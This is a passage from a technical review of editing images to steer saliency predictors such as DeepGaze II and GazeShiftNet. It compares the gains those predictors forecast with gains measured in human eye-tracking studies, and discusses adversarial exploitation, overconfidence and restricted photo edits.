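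A pattern designed to change one score may also have little effect on another. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) used pictures altered to make networks misname objects. The SALICON predictor, which builds its map with the same networks, still gave good maps for these pictures. We would expect this from the linear case if the two scores have largely unrelated weights. Some digital noise in a poster is therefore unlikely to mislead a predictor badly, but changes optimized against that predictor may well do so.

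Even a linear model can fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, in a direction based on the signs of the model's weights, it misclassified 99%. People could see the changes but still read the digits easily.

Real predictors are not weighted sums, however, and the linear account does not describe deep networks very well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's main assumption, that a network behaves almost linearly along the line from a picture to its adversarial version. It traced the exact behaviour of image classifiers along that line and found it considerably less linear than in random directions. The kettle calculation therefore shows how invisible changes *can* add up, but does not estimate their effect in DeepGaze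 II.

A more recent explanation is superposition. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and activating one also slightly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this interference is small on ordinary inputs but can be large in the worst case, which is what an optimizer searches for. In DeepGaze II, for instance, a faint mixture of other patterns might activate a feature that normally responds to faces, even though the picture contains no face.

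The evidence for this comes mostly from small artificial networks. In these networks, the 2025 study found that changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the network was to fool, and that changing how easy it was to fool changed the amount of superposition. The study could not show that superposition causes the weakness in real networks, because the researchers had no way to control superposition there. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also used artificial settings, and found that the attacks an optimizer discovered closely matched those the paper's theory predicted from the overlaps between features. Both studies make superposition a credible cause, but neither tested an attention predictor.

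### Would a second predictor notice?

A designer might check the optimized kettle poster with a second model. If the pattern only exploits the first model's errors, the second should predict little or no gain.

The 2019 attack study suggests that this would often work, because patterns made for one attention predictor had only a weak effect on others. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues note that image classifiers with different designs often make mistakes on the same adversarial example. The superposition account attributes this to networks developing similar overlaps when they are trained on similar data. Attention predictors tend to learn from the same few gaze datasets, and many are built on the same recognition networks, so it is a little surprising that they don't share more errors. Agreement between two closely related predictors is probably weaker evidence than agreement between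 two very different ones.

A second predictor also stops being an independent check once the optimizer can use it too. Che, Borji and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Against Deep Saliency Models Powered by Non-Redundant Priors*, tested 18 attention predictors against 16 attacks, some with access to a model's internal workings and some without. Their own method uses patterns made for models it can inspect to guess which pixels are likely to matter, then estimates from the hidden model's outputs how to change those pixels. So a pattern that barely works on another predictor can still be a good starting point for attacking it.

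The Doshisha team also succeeded without access to the attacked model's internals, by trying changes to selected pixels. A company that shows its customers only heatmaps therefore can't assume that its predictor is safe from this kind of search. Even if a customer doesn't intend an attack, a program that submits thousands of variants of a poster and keeps those that score best will also find the model's errors, though much less efficiently.

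All the attention predictors in these studies are older than the current leaders. Nobody seems to have published an attack with free pixel changes on DeepGaze MSDB or on the 2026 model of Zhao and colleagues. Zhao's model takes its visual features from a lightly retrained DINOv3, a much newer network than VGG-19. Better features may well make some errors rarer, but both models still turn a very large number of pixel values into a simple map through steps that an optimizer can follow. It would be surprising if they were immune, but how much they would resist is unknown.

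Newer gaze models have at least proved vulnerable to tampering with their training data. In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted false examples in the data used to train GazeFormer, which predicts the order and duration of fixations. They found no defence that reliably stopped the attack while preserving normal accuracy.

### Scribbled text

To avoid invisible exploits, Gatys and colleagues switched from adjusting the pixels of individual photographs to training a network to edit them. The network takes a photograph and a target map and produces an altered photograph. Because it uses the same weights for every picture in a large collection, it can't produce a special pattern of noise for each one and has to make changes that raise the prediction more generally.

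The researchers compared their own design with two existing ones, ResNet-9 and U-Net. Both existing designs produced unnatural distortions that looked like scribbled text where the target map specified more gaze, for example on a dog's head. Text is one of the features that most strongly attract fixations, and DeepGaze II had learned this from its training data, so text-like marks raised its predicted gaze on almost any picture.

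Gatys and colleagues' own network did not draw scribbles. They gave it the same VGG-19 features that DeepGaze II uses, hoping this would help it enhance what was already in a picture instead of drawing on it. But when they trained it without the three terms for naturalness, it too distorted the pictures badly. Their eye-tracking experiment showed that even the final network changed the model's predictions more than it changed where people looked.

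DeepGaze II may be right about the scribbles. If people would look at them as much as it predicts, the scribbles do attract attention, though in a way nobody wanted, whereas if people would ignore them, they are visible adversarial examples. Nobody has settled this, because Gatys and colleagues showed their viewers only the originals and the pictures made by their own network.

There is some reason to think that people would look at the marks. *Visual Attention is Attracted by Text Features Even in Scenes without Text* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2012) found that things with the visual features of text attract gaze even when there is nothing to read. But how strongly real text attracts gaze also depends on whether viewers know the writing system, and a scribble doesn't belong to any. People might well glance at the marks, see that they mean nothing, and move on. The realised share would then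 be between 0 and 1.

Even a realised share of 1 would not satisfy the client, because viewers would be looking at scribbles where the kettle is. Gatys and colleagues similarly note that a bright red dot would guide people's gaze but would hardly be an interesting way to edit a picture. In such cases the prediction can be perfectly accurate, but the target is flawed because it includes only gaze on a region and leaves out everything else the designer cares about.

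The two kinds of exploit therefore call for different checks. Anyone who glances at the poster will notice the scribbles covering the kettle, but an eye tracker might record a success. An invisible pattern leaves the poster looking fine, so only gaze data will show that people's gaze has not changed.

With current image generators, the shortcuts are less absurd. In *Amplify What You Gaze At*, Dang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a generator to make a chosen object stand out. They scored the pictures with Zhao and colleagues' predictor and also measured eight simple properties, such as the object's size and sharpness. Instructing an editing model to make the object more salient raised the score mainly by blurring the background. Methods that reworded the generator's instructions tended to enlarge the object, move it towards the centre, and increase brightness and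 contrast.

These methods did not search for errors in the predictor, so the comparison shows which visible changes tend to go with a higher score, but not how far an optimizer could push them. Dang and colleagues regard such changes as shortcuts and designed their own method to rely on them less. But photographers blur backgrounds to direct attention to their subject, and people do tend to look at the centre of an image. Whether moving the kettle to the centre or adding text counts as an exploit depends on what the designer was free to change. Few clients would object if a designer printed "half price" next to the kettle, although this relies on people's tendency to look at text, as the scribbling networks did.

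## How much of the predicted gain shows up in human gaze?

In the clearest test, people's gaze usually moved in the intended direction, but only about a fifth to a third as much as predicted. In this 2017 experiment, Gatys and colleagues recorded where people looked in photographs that a network had edited to change DeepGaze II's predictions, then compared the recordings with the predictions for the same photographs. Few later studies have reported both the predicted and the measured change.

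### One network for every photograph

The editing network starts from the same 2,560 VGG-19 feature maps that DeepGaze II uses, at a sixteenth of the photograph's height and width. Six blocks of layers transform these maps, and four more stages enlarge the result into a full-sized picture. At every stage the network also receives the original photograph and the target saliency map, which helps it keep fine detail.

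Gatys and colleagues made the targets by altering the scores that DeepGaze II gave each training photograph. One method added a constant between −4 and 4 to the scores inside an object's outline. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding 4 multiplies the object's total by about 55 before normalization, which would raise the kettle's predicted share from 10% to 86%. The other method multiplied every score in the photograph by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Factors above 1 concentrate the predicted gaze on a few places, and factors below 1 spread it out. The researchers trained a separate network for each method.

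The loss has the four terms described earlier. The three that are meant to keep the picture natural work as follows:

- L_feature is the mean squared difference between the original and the edited picture in a late layer of VGG-19, which responds more to content than to exact pixels.
- L_texture compares how strongly pairs of visual patterns occur together in the two pictures, wherever they occur. It does this in five layers of VGG-19.
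- L_adversarial comes from a second network that scores patches 70 pixels wide, aiming for 1 on original patches and 0 on edited ones. Each patch adds (1 − score)² to the editing network's loss. The second network keeps learning during training, so it can learn to spot a mark that the editing network leaves repeatedly.

Training looks for one set of weights θ that makes the average loss over all photographs I and target maps p as small as possible:

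θ_best = argmin E[L(I, p, θ)]

The editing network trained for 150,000 steps on four photographs at a time, or 600,000 edits in all. A faint pattern that works on only one photograph, like those produced by direct pixel optimization, hardly lowers the average across photographs, so training favours changes that work on many.

This makes adversarial solutions rarer but doesn't rule them out. An exploit that works on most photographs lowers the average loss just as well as a change that people would respond to, and the scribbled text may have been such an exploit. The network could also, in principle, learn to produce a faint pattern suited to each new photograph. Gatys and colleagues found about the same loss on 1,000 new photographs as on the training photographs, so the edits carried over to new pictures, but this test measured their effect only on DeepGaze II.

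### Predicted and measured changes

For the eye-tracking experiment, the researchers chose 24 photographs not used in training and made two edited versions of each. For 21 photographs, they edited the two versions to move gaze in opposite ways, for example towards one dog or towards another. For the other three, they edited one version to spread gaze out and the other to concentrate it.

Twenty-three people looked freely at all 72 pictures for three seconds each while a laboratory eye tracker recorded one eye 500 times a second. They saw the pictures in three blocks, each containing one version of every photograph. The researchers varied the order of the blocks so that each version came first for about a third of the viewers.

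They then added up the measured saliency map inside each object's outline, which gives the object's share of gaze, and did the same with DeepGaze II's map. The last column divides the measured change by the predicted one:

| Aim of the edit | Predicted change | Measured change | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More gaze on an object | +43 points | +9 points | 0.21 |
| Less gaze on an object | −15 points | −4 points | 0.27 |
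| Gaze more spread out | +0.89 bits | +0.19 bits | 0.21 |
| Gaze more concentrated | −1.32 bits | −0.48 bits | 0.36 |

The last two rows give entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is higher when gaze is spread more evenly over the picture. If the same share of the predicted gain appeared in human gaze for the kettle poster, a predicted gain of 15 percentage points would become a real gain of about 3.

The differences between the rows probably mean little. The published averages are rounded, so a measured fall of "4 points" could give a realised share from about 0.23 to 0.31. The realised share also depends on the scale used. Relative to the object's original share, gaze rose by 43% where the model predicted 142% and fell by 22% where it predicted 74%, which gives a realised share of 0.30 in both directions.

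The entropy results come from only three photographs and were erratic. In one, entropy rose by 0.76 bits, against a prediction of 1.08. The average rise was only 0.19 bits, so the changes in the other two must add up to a fall of about 0.19 bits. This means that in at least one photograph, people's gaze became more concentrated after an edit meant to spread it out.

Still, the edits raised an object's share of gaze by 43% on average, which is a substantial effect. They affected both people and the predictor, unlike direct pixel optimization, which produced pictures that looked the same as the originals.

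### Objects that people looked at more instead of less

Some edits had the opposite of the intended effect. One was meant to draw gaze away from a man, and DeepGaze II predicted that his share of gaze would fall by 32 points, but it rose by 7. In another photograph, a girl's share also rose by 7 points, although the model predicted a fall of 10.

Gatys and colleagues attribute such failures to the meaning of what a picture shows. People kept looking at the man's face in the middle of the picture even though the edit had lowered the amount of gaze predicted there. They suspect that only a severe change, such as deleting the face, would have drawn people's gaze away, and their network had not learned to make such changes.

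That may be right, but it isn't the whole explanation for the man. The study gives each change both in points and as a percentage of the original share, so dividing one by the other recovers the original shares, approximately:

| Object | Original, predicted | Original, measured | Edited, predicted | Edited, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 22% | 22% | 86% | 39% |
| The other dog | 20% | 24% | 74% | 41% |
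| Horse | 21% | 23% | 77% | 38% |
| Man | 73% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| Girl | 12% | 5% | 2% | 12% |

DeepGaze II was nearly right about the original photographs of the dogs and the horse but badly wrong about the edited ones. For the man, it predicted about twice his real share of gaze in the original and was close for the edited picture. Most of the predicted fall therefore came from the overestimate disappearing rather than from people looking at him less. A designer who sees a large predicted change can't tell from it whether the model is wrong about the original or the edited picture.

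### Could the viewers explain the result?

Everyone saw each photograph three times, in slightly different versions, so memory could have affected where they looked. The researchers checked this by analysing only each person's first block. In that analysis, targeted objects gained 8 points instead of 9 and lost 3 instead of 4. These figures are rough because only about eight people saw each version in their first block, but there is no sign in them that repetition caused the shortfall.

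Some participants also knew the general research question and might have deliberately looked at whatever seemed edited, inflating the measured gains. The researchers therefore analyzed first fixations alone, which people can hardly control. The effects grew to a gain of 15 points and a loss of 10, so deliberate looking probably didn't produce the main result.

The first-fixation figures also matter for the kettle, which the client wants people to notice first. The edits seem to have influenced where people looked first more than where they looked over the full three seconds. In one photograph, a bicycle's share of first fixations rose from zero to 31% after the edit, while its share of all fixations rose by only 12 points. But each version has only 23 first fixations, one per person.

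The way the researchers measured gaze could have hidden some of the gain. They estimated each human map by blurring the fixations and mixing in an even spread and a centre bias, which moves some gaze from inside an object's outline to outside it. Agrawal and colleagues showed that such choices can noticeably change the maps used in benchmarks. But blurring would explain the whole difference only if it removed about four fifths of the true gain, and the measured shares of gaze on the dogs and horse in the original photographs agreed well with the predictions. Counting the raw fixations inside each outline would show how much of the gain was hidden.

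### Three explanations for the shortfall

The predictor may have been overconfident, it may have made ordinary errors unrelated to optimization, or the editing network may have exploited it. All three can happen at once, but they have different remedies, so it matters how much each contributed.

An overconfident predictor ranks places correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. *DeepGaze IIE* (Linardos, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for this that divides each predicted map into areas that should receive equal numbers of fixations, from the most concentrated area to the most diffuse, and then counts the real fixations in each. With four areas, each should get 25% of the fixations, so the model is overconfident if the most concentrated area gets only 15%.

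In tests, models of DeepGaze II's general design, each built on one newer recognition network, were fairly well calibrated on photographs from the dataset they were trained on, but strongly overconfident on two other datasets. Averaging models built on different recognition networks almost eliminated the overconfidence, while averaging several copies built on the same network did not. DeepGaze II relies on a single recognition network, so it may well have been overconfident about the photographs in the gaze experiment.

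The model would have to be very overconfident for that to explain the whole shortfall. For one of the dogs, the predicted share of fixations rose from 22% to 86%, which multiplies the odds of a fixation on the dog by 22. The measured share rose from 22% to 39%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3. Since 2.3 to the power of 3.7 is about 22, the model would have to exaggerate differences in score almost fourfold. That is a lot for a model whose training penalizes exaggeration on ordinary photographs. But its accuracy on the original dog doesn't rule this out, because an object with a middling score keeps about the same share however much the model exaggerates.

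A simple test could show whether overconfidence causes the shortfall. Researchers could use the gaze data from the 24 original photographs to fit the priority scaling, the number that controls how strongly scores affect predicted gaze, and then predict gaze on the edited photographs. If overconfidence is the cause, the shortfall should mostly disappear. Kümmerer and colleagues needed only five to ten images to improve a predictor by adjusting a few such numbers. Gatys and colleagues published their gaze recordings, so this test needs no new eye tracking.

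Predictors also make mistakes on pictures that nobody has optimized, as DeepGaze II did with the original photograph of the man. *Invariance Analysis of Saliency Models versus Human Gaze During Scene Free Viewing* (2018) compared predictions with human gaze on pictures distorted in 19 ways, none designed to fool a predictor. Deep models did better on average than older ones but failed on some distortions, including severe noise and extremely low contrast. An edited photograph could cause a similar failure just because it is unusual.

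The predicted changes were usually too large, which suggests a systematic error, because random errors would fall in both directions and should partly cancel over 21 photographs. DeepGaze II may give too much weight to appearance and too little to meaning. It would then overestimate the effect of any edit that changes how an object looks without changing why people look at it, even an edit made by hand by a photographer.

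Researchers can find out by measuring gaze on edits of similar kind and size that the predictor did not help choose. If the share of the predicted gain that appears in gaze is just as low for those edits, ordinary error is enough to explain the result. Arnold and Küpfer (2024) provide the closest published comparison in *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence*. They added a prominent object to three protest photographs and removed one from four others, then tracked the eyes of 54 people. Each person saw one version of each photograph for ten seconds.

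Even the 1998 model of Itti and colleagues partly predicted the changes in gaze. Where it predicted a larger increase in saliency, people fixated more often, looked for longer and returned more often, though there was no reliable effect on first fixations. However, adding a whole object is a much bigger change than retouching one. The study also relates saliency scores to numbers of fixations, so it doesn't give the share of the predicted gain that appeared in human gaze.

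In *Look here! A parametric learning based approach to redirect visual attention*, Mejjati, Gomez and colleagues (2020) tested an older editing method that had not been optimized against their predictor. Across 64 photographs, the predicted gain was 2.24 in the study's units, but the measured change was −0.28. Ordinary error and noise can therefore eliminate a predicted gain even when the editing method does not exploit the predictor's flaws.

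The exploitation explanation is that the editing network finds changes that affect DeepGaze II much more than they affect people. This fits Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Gatys and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude that their edits still had "an adversarial component". The dogs and the horse fit it well, because the large errors appeared only after optimization.

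If the edits exploited one predictor, a different one should predict a smaller gain. Mejjati and colleagues ran the editing network on new photographs and used two predictors to compare its gains with those of the older editing method. When scored with DeepGaze, the model that had guided its training, the network achieved 53% of the older method's gain on one set and 59% on another. When scored with the other predictor, it achieved none of the older method's gain on the first set and 15% on the second.

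This is the best evidence for exploitation, but it has two weaknesses. The target maps came from pictures made by Mejjati and colleagues' own system, so they weren't the usual kind of target for the network. The two predictors also gave conflicting results for edits that hadn't targeted either one. For example, one method by Mateescu and Bajić recolours an object to contrast with its background, sometimes turning whole people blue. On the first set of photographs, DeepGaze predicted less than a tenth of the yardstick's gain for this method, while the other predictor scored the two about equally. Human viewers responded more strongly to the recolouring than to the yardstick.

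A stronger test would make edits of increasing strength and measure gaze at each step. If the network is exploiting the model, the fraction of the predicted gain that appears in human gaze should fall as optimization pressure rises, because more of the network's changes will affect only the model. If the model is only overconfident, that fraction should stay level or even rise, since the predicted share of gaze can't go above 100%. Gatys and colleagues could adjust the strength of their edits interactively, but they recorded gaze at only one setting for each version.

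Exploitation of the model's errors probably explains a good part of the shortfall, given that direct pixel optimization easily shifted DeepGaze II's predictions and a second predictor predicted little of the same gain. But the published figures don't show how much of the shortfall remains after accounting for overconfidence and ordinary error.

### Later measurements

Mejjati and colleagues also reported predicted and measured gains for their own system, which adjusts settings such as exposure and colour. On cluttered photographs, its predicted gain was 1.99 and its measured gain was 0.44, a ratio of 0.22. The recolouring method, which did not use the predictor as its target, had a predicted gain of 1.27 and a measured gain of 1.16, a ratio of 0.91.

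The close match with the realised share of 0.21 in the 2017 experiment is partly luck. The predicted figures are averages over thousands of photographs, while the measured ones come from 50 photographs with about 50 gaze points each. The differences between methods were not statistically significant.

On 30 stock photographs, the same system's edits had a predicted gain of 4.19 and a measured gain of 11.79. Edits by people experienced with photo software had a predicted gain of 1.74 and a measured gain of 4.27. Both measured gains were more than twice the predicted ones, so the two scales may not match on these photographs. Comparing the ratio of measured to predicted gain for the two kinds of edit avoids most of this problem. The ratio was 2.8 for the system, which had optimized against the predictor, and 2.5 for the people, so optimization did not visibly lower the ratio here. The shortfall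 evidently depends on the photographs and the method, so the ratio of 0.2 can't be applied generally.

Most other studies don't report both the predicted gain and the gain in human gaze. Aydemir, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation via Latent Diffusion for Saliency Prediction*, used an image generator to raise the contrast, brightness or colour of chosen regions and tracked the eyes of eight people looking at 150 edited pictures. Fixations on those regions increased significantly, but the paper doesn't report the size of the increase. *GazeFusion* (2024) compares gaze on generated pictures with the saliency maps the researchers requested, so it measures similarity to a target rather than a gain over an earlier version.

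In September 2026, Dang and colleagues reported a method for a current image generator that raised the average predicted score of a chosen object from 0.18 to 0.28. In a study with 26 people, the method won 69% of the votes against its strongest rival on how well the chosen object stood out. Participants only chose between pictures, so nobody knows how much of the predicted rise would appear in their gaze. No one seems to have repeated the 2017 experiment with DeepGaze MSDB or another recent predictor as the target.

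## Do restricted photo edits move real viewers?

Restricted photo edits usually move people's gaze in the intended direction, but attention models are poor at predicting which edit will move it most. In the most informative comparison, from 2020, the editing method with the smallest predicted gain had the largest measured gain. The strongest results come from edits that draw attention away from a distracting object. This is easier than drawing attention to an object if the edit can make the distracting one disappear.

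### A few settings instead of every pixel

An editor with only a few settings can produce few of the adversarial patterns that changing pixels freely can. GazeShiftNet, built by Mejjati and colleagues, uses 35 numbers for the object that should attract attention and another 35 for the rest of the picture. Sharpness, exposure and contrast take one number each, a tone curve takes eight, and the curves for red, green and blue take eight each.

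Each setting also changes all the pixels in its region by the same rule. In the earlier example of a kettle score with 786,432 small weights, one for each number in the picture, changing every number by 2 brightness steps raised the score by 0.62, but only because each change matched the sign of its weight. An exposure slider that brightens the whole picture by 2 steps can't match the signs, so the positive and negative weights mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.0007, as it would with random noise. The slider can change the score more than that only if the predictor responds consistently to brightness, and such a response is more likely to be something the predictor learned from people's gaze.

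Aberman and colleagues write the restricted search as:

θ_best = argmin [L_sal(O_θ(I)) + β L_sim(O_θ(I), I) + γ Γ(θ)]

O_θ is an editing operation, such as recolouring, and θ is its settings. L_sal measures how far the predicted saliency in the chosen region is from the target, usually zero. L_sim penalizes changes outside the region, and Γ keeps some kinds of settings smooth. The optimizer adjusts θ rather than the pixels, so it can produce only pictures that the operation can make.

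Aberman and colleagues also tried letting the pixels change freely and penalizing rough texture, instead of restricting the edits. The pictures looked unnatural whether the penalty was weak or strong, so favoring smoothness didn't protect the predictor from being exploited the way a limited set of edits did.

But an edit with few settings can still be drastic. GazeShiftNet's exposure setting can make the kettle up to eight times brighter. *Realistic Saliency Guided Image Enhancement* (Miangoleh, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman recoloured green, whom a predictor rated as inconspicuous although people would find her jarring. Predictors are trained on unedited photographs, which provide little basis for rating a green woman. Restricting the settings rules out invisible patterns, but the edited picture must also look like an ordinary photograph for the predictor to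 be reliable.

### How GazeShiftNet chooses its edits

GazeShiftNet takes a photograph and the outline of an object, and a network outputs the 70 settings. Fixed functions then use these settings to sharpen the image and adjust its exposure, contrast, tone and colour, in that order. The background has its own settings because, in a cluttered picture, dimming the surroundings can be easier than making the object stand out more.

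During training, the network tries to minimize:

L = −D(I′) − (λ/|M|) Σ s(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the |M| pixels inside the object's outline, and s is the predicted saliency of the edited picture I′. D is the score from a critic, which plays the same role as the second network in Gatys and colleagues' training. The weight λ is 25,000 because the predictor's softmax makes each value of s very small. Mejjati and colleagues note that the saliency term alone would produce unrealistic pictures, so the critic has to restrict the edits that the sliders allow.

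They trained the network on about 50,000 photographs and then tested variants with different settings. They scored each variant by the predicted gain and by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a neural network. Both figures are multiplied by 100:

| Settings allowed | Predicted gain | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, exposure and contrast | 1.47 | 1.76 |
| All five kinds | 3.80 | 5.96 |
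| All five kinds and saturation | 4.84 | 9.70 |
| Tone and colour only | 5.33 | 10.97 |

The variant that adjusted only tone and colour had fewer settings than the full system but changed the pictures more, and the results often looked unrealistic. So the number of settings is only a rough guide to optimization pressure.

Another variant applied the same average settings to every photograph and had a predicted gain of 1.95, so about half of the full system's predicted gain came from general edits, such as brightening the object and darkening everything else. The researchers didn't record gaze for any of these variants, so it isn't clear whether the stronger ones would have shifted real viewers' gaze more, as predicted.

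### The lowest prediction and the largest effect

Mejjati and colleagues compared their method with three others on human viewers, using 64 photographs from the Mechrez dataset. MEC, from *Saliency Driven Image Manipulation* (2016), replaces parts of the object with patches from elsewhere in the same picture. HAG mostly alters the colours and brightness of the background. HOR, by Mateescu and Bajić, changes only the object's hue.

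They measured attention with an online method called CodeCharts. A participant looks at a picture for three seconds, then a grid of short codes briefly replaces it, and the participant types the code they saw last. This gives one gaze point per person, for the moment when the picture disappeared. Each picture had gaze points from about 50 people.

The gains below are the average increases in saliency inside the object's outline, multiplied by 100. Other participants rated fidelity by comparing each edited picture with its original, on a scale from 0 (highly edited) to 3 (not edited):

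| Method | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeShiftNet | 3.80 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| MEC | 3.42 | 0.42 | 1.34 |
| HAG | 2.24 | −0.28 | 1.86 |
| HOR | 1.74 | 1.20 | 1.46 |

HOR's predicted gain was less than half of GazeShiftNet's, but its measured gain was more than twice as large. The other three methods ranked in the same order on both measures. The predicted and measured maps may not share a scale, so the measured gain as a share of the predicted gain (0.14 for GazeShiftNet and 0.69 for HOR) is uncertain, but a difference in scale can't change the rankings.

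HOR also led when Mejjati and colleagues divided each gain by the region's original attention, with 18% against GazeShiftNet's 12%. The two methods tied on the correlation between the human map and the object's outline. On the cluttered photographs discussed earlier, HOR again had the smallest predicted gain of the methods tested on people but the largest measured gain. The predicted gains were averaged over the whole collection, and the measured gains came from a sample of 50. On 30 stock photographs, however, the researchers report that GazeShiftNet had the larger effect on attention.

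These measurements are noisy because each picture has about 50 gaze points. A region that truly attracts 10% of gaze would get five points on average, but could easily get anywhere from one to nine. The differences in measured attention between the methods were not statistically significant, so HOR's lead could be partly luck.

The measuring method is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the predictor was trained on data from the same method, CodeCharts. The predictor could have learned any quirks in how CodeCharts records gaze, which should bring its predictions closer to the measurements. The comparison therefore rather favours the predictor, and a test with a laboratory eye tracker could have shown a larger gap.

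Exploitation can explain only part of the reversal. GazeShiftNet was optimized against this predictor, so its predicted gain was probably inflated. But MEC and HAG were not, and the predictor still ranked both above HOR. The predictor seems to have scored HOR's edits too low, perhaps because its training photographs contained few people colored blue.

This kind of error makes an optimizer's results worse, even though the optimizer doesn't exploit it. If the predictor underestimates how much an edit would affect viewers, the optimizer rejects that edit and picks another. A designer who compared only the predicted scores of the finished kettle posters would never learn that the rejected one worked better.

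### Choosing a hue without a gaze model

HOR chooses its edit with a single number, the angle φ by which to turn the object's colours around the colour wheel. Mateescu (2014), in *Visual Attention Retargeting*, describes the steps. The program first separates hue from lightness and from the strength of the colour, and leaves the last two alone. It then makes one histogram of the hues inside the object, p_R, and another of the hues around it, p_S. Greyish pixels count for less because their hue is uncertain. Finally, it tries φ in steps of one degree and looks for the angle that makes the histograms most different, as measured by KL divergence:

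φ_best = argmax D(p_S(h) ‖ p_R(h + φ))

For an orange kettle in a uniformly orange kitchen, the program shifts the kettle's hue halfway around the colour wheel, which makes it blue. The program relies on an old finding from vision research, that people notice things that differ in colour from their surroundings. It doesn't use a learned model to predict where people will look.

Mateescu tested the method with an eye tracker on 34 pictures, each shown for four seconds. Twelve people saw the originals and eight others saw the recoloured versions. On average, viewers of the originals made 19 of their 286 fixations (about 7%) on the chosen regions, and viewers of the recoloured pictures made 53 of 296 (about 18%).

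That 11-point gain is slightly larger than the 9 points Gatys and colleagues' network achieved, but the pictures, viewers and regions all differed, so it doesn't prove that recolouring is better. The groups were also small, and people vary in where they look. Still, the gain is independent evidence that HOR's effect on the crowdsourced gaze data was more than noise.

A second method in the same thesis rotates a region so that its edges run across those around it. This raised fixations near the region from 54 of 4,053 to 99 of 4,024. The increase is only about one percentage point because Mateescu deliberately chose uninteresting regions.

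### What the extra attention costs

The kettle's maker may not want it shown in blue, even if more people look at it. On the 50 cluttered photographs, HOR's measured gain was 2.6 times GazeShiftNet's, but its fidelity was rated 1.03, compared with 2.01 for GazeShiftNet. People who hadn't seen the originals also rated HOR's pictures less realistic, at 0.98 compared with 1.67 on a similar scale.

On the Mechrez images, all four methods had similar realism ratings, between 1.38 and 1.47. Mejjati and colleagues attribute this to the outlines, many of which covered only part of an object, such as a shirt, and a blue shirt looks as natural as a grey one. In the cluttered photographs, the outlines covered whole objects, including people. A recoloured shirt is realistic but not faithful to the original picture, so a designer has to decide whether realism or faithfulness matters.

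Giving up fidelity doesn't always increase attention. MEC's edits to the Mechrez images had lower fidelity than HOR's but only about a third of the measured gain in attention. The conclusions about fidelity are also uncertain, because Mejjati and colleagues report in the main paper that several differences in fidelity were statistically significant, but write in the supplement that no differences between methods were significant on any measure.

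Professional photo editors face a similar trade-off. On the 30 stock photographs, their edits looked more realistic than GazeShiftNet's (1.42 against 1.07) but increased attention less. The comparison was not entirely fair to the professionals, because the instructions encouraged subtle edits and the researchers removed edits with very strong effects. It doesn't show that GazeShiftNet is better than a professional who is free to make the object as conspicuous as possible.

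Ideally, an edit would draw viewers' attention without their noticing the change. Mateescu tried this by making a region flicker between high and low contrast 50 times a second, too fast for viewers to see. On natural pictures, the flicker seemed on average to repel attention, although earlier experiments with simple shapes had suggested that it attracts attention.

### Removing a distractor

Aberman and colleagues used a variant of EML-Net, another deep attention predictor, to guide four operations that make distracting objects less noticeable:

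- Recolouring keeps the region's lightness and changes its colours. Pixels that start with the same colour get the same change.
- Warping moves nearby parts of the picture over the distractor until it is covered.
- A small convolutional network learns to camouflage the object. It starts by learning to reproduce the original picture, and only then does the optimizer begin to reduce the predicted saliency.
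- A GAN, a generator that can produce only pictures of one kind, such as faces or churches, replaces the region with something plausible. It may close a person's eyes or cover a building with trees.

These restrictions differ in strength. The small network can represent many kinds of change, and the researchers warn that it can easily produce images on which the predictor is unreliable. It depends heavily on the penalty for changing the rest of the picture. Warping can only move existing parts of the picture. An awkward join would have high predicted saliency, so the optimizer tends to fill the gap neatly.

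In the gaze study, 20 people looked at 31 pictures for five seconds each while a phone's front camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw either the original or the edited version of a picture, so memory of one version couldn't affect how they viewed the other. Average gaze saliency in the chosen regions fell from 0.2 to 0.08, and average viewing time there fell from 215.5 to 116.3 milliseconds. Both changes were statistically significant.

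Most viewers probably ignored the distractors even before the edits, so the edits roughly halved an amount of attention that was already small. Viewing time on the distractors in the original photos was 215.5 milliseconds, about 4% of the five seconds. The average time until someone first looked at the region rose from 4,111 milliseconds to 4,502 after editing. Aberman and colleagues recorded five seconds for anyone who never looked, so if those who did look took two seconds on average, only about 30% looked at the distractor in the original and 17% in the edited version.

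We can't tell from the study how much of the predicted reduction was real. One table gives the reductions in measured gaze as 43.1% for recolouring, 92.9% for warping and 53.3% for the small network. Another table gives the same percentages as reductions in *predicted* saliency. If both were correct, the measured reductions would exactly match the predicted ones for three very different operations, which is hard to believe. One of the tables is probably wrong, but we can't tell which from the paper.

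The researchers did check whether the predictor remained accurate on edited pictures:

| Measure | Original pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.829 | 0.825 |
| NSS | 1.275 | 1.167 |
| KL divergence | 0.745 | 0.854 |

The paper's description of this as little to no change is fair for AUC, but NSS fell by 8% and KL divergence rose by 15%. The centre bias alone, which ignores the picture, had an NSS of 0.714 on both sets, so the predictor lost about a fifth of its advantage over that baseline.

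This loss could occur without exploitation, because people may look around more freely once a conspicuous object is gone, which makes their gaze harder to predict. The scores also cover the whole picture, and the distractor received only a small part of the gaze, so even a large error about the edited region might barely affect them. Comparing the predicted and measured change within each region would be a more useful check.

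### Why taking attention away can be easier

The simplest way to stop people looking at an object is to remove it. If an edit replaces a sign with plain wall, the predictor has to capture little more than the fact that people rarely look at plain wall. Drawing attention to an object is harder. A kettle, for example, competes with a face and a headline in the same photo, so the predictor has to estimate how strongly people respond to all three.

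Errors also matter less when the predicted share of gaze is close to zero. If the predictor predicts that a blank patch of wall will get no gaze and it actually gets 1%, the edit has still worked. A prediction that the kettle will reach 25% could be off by much more.

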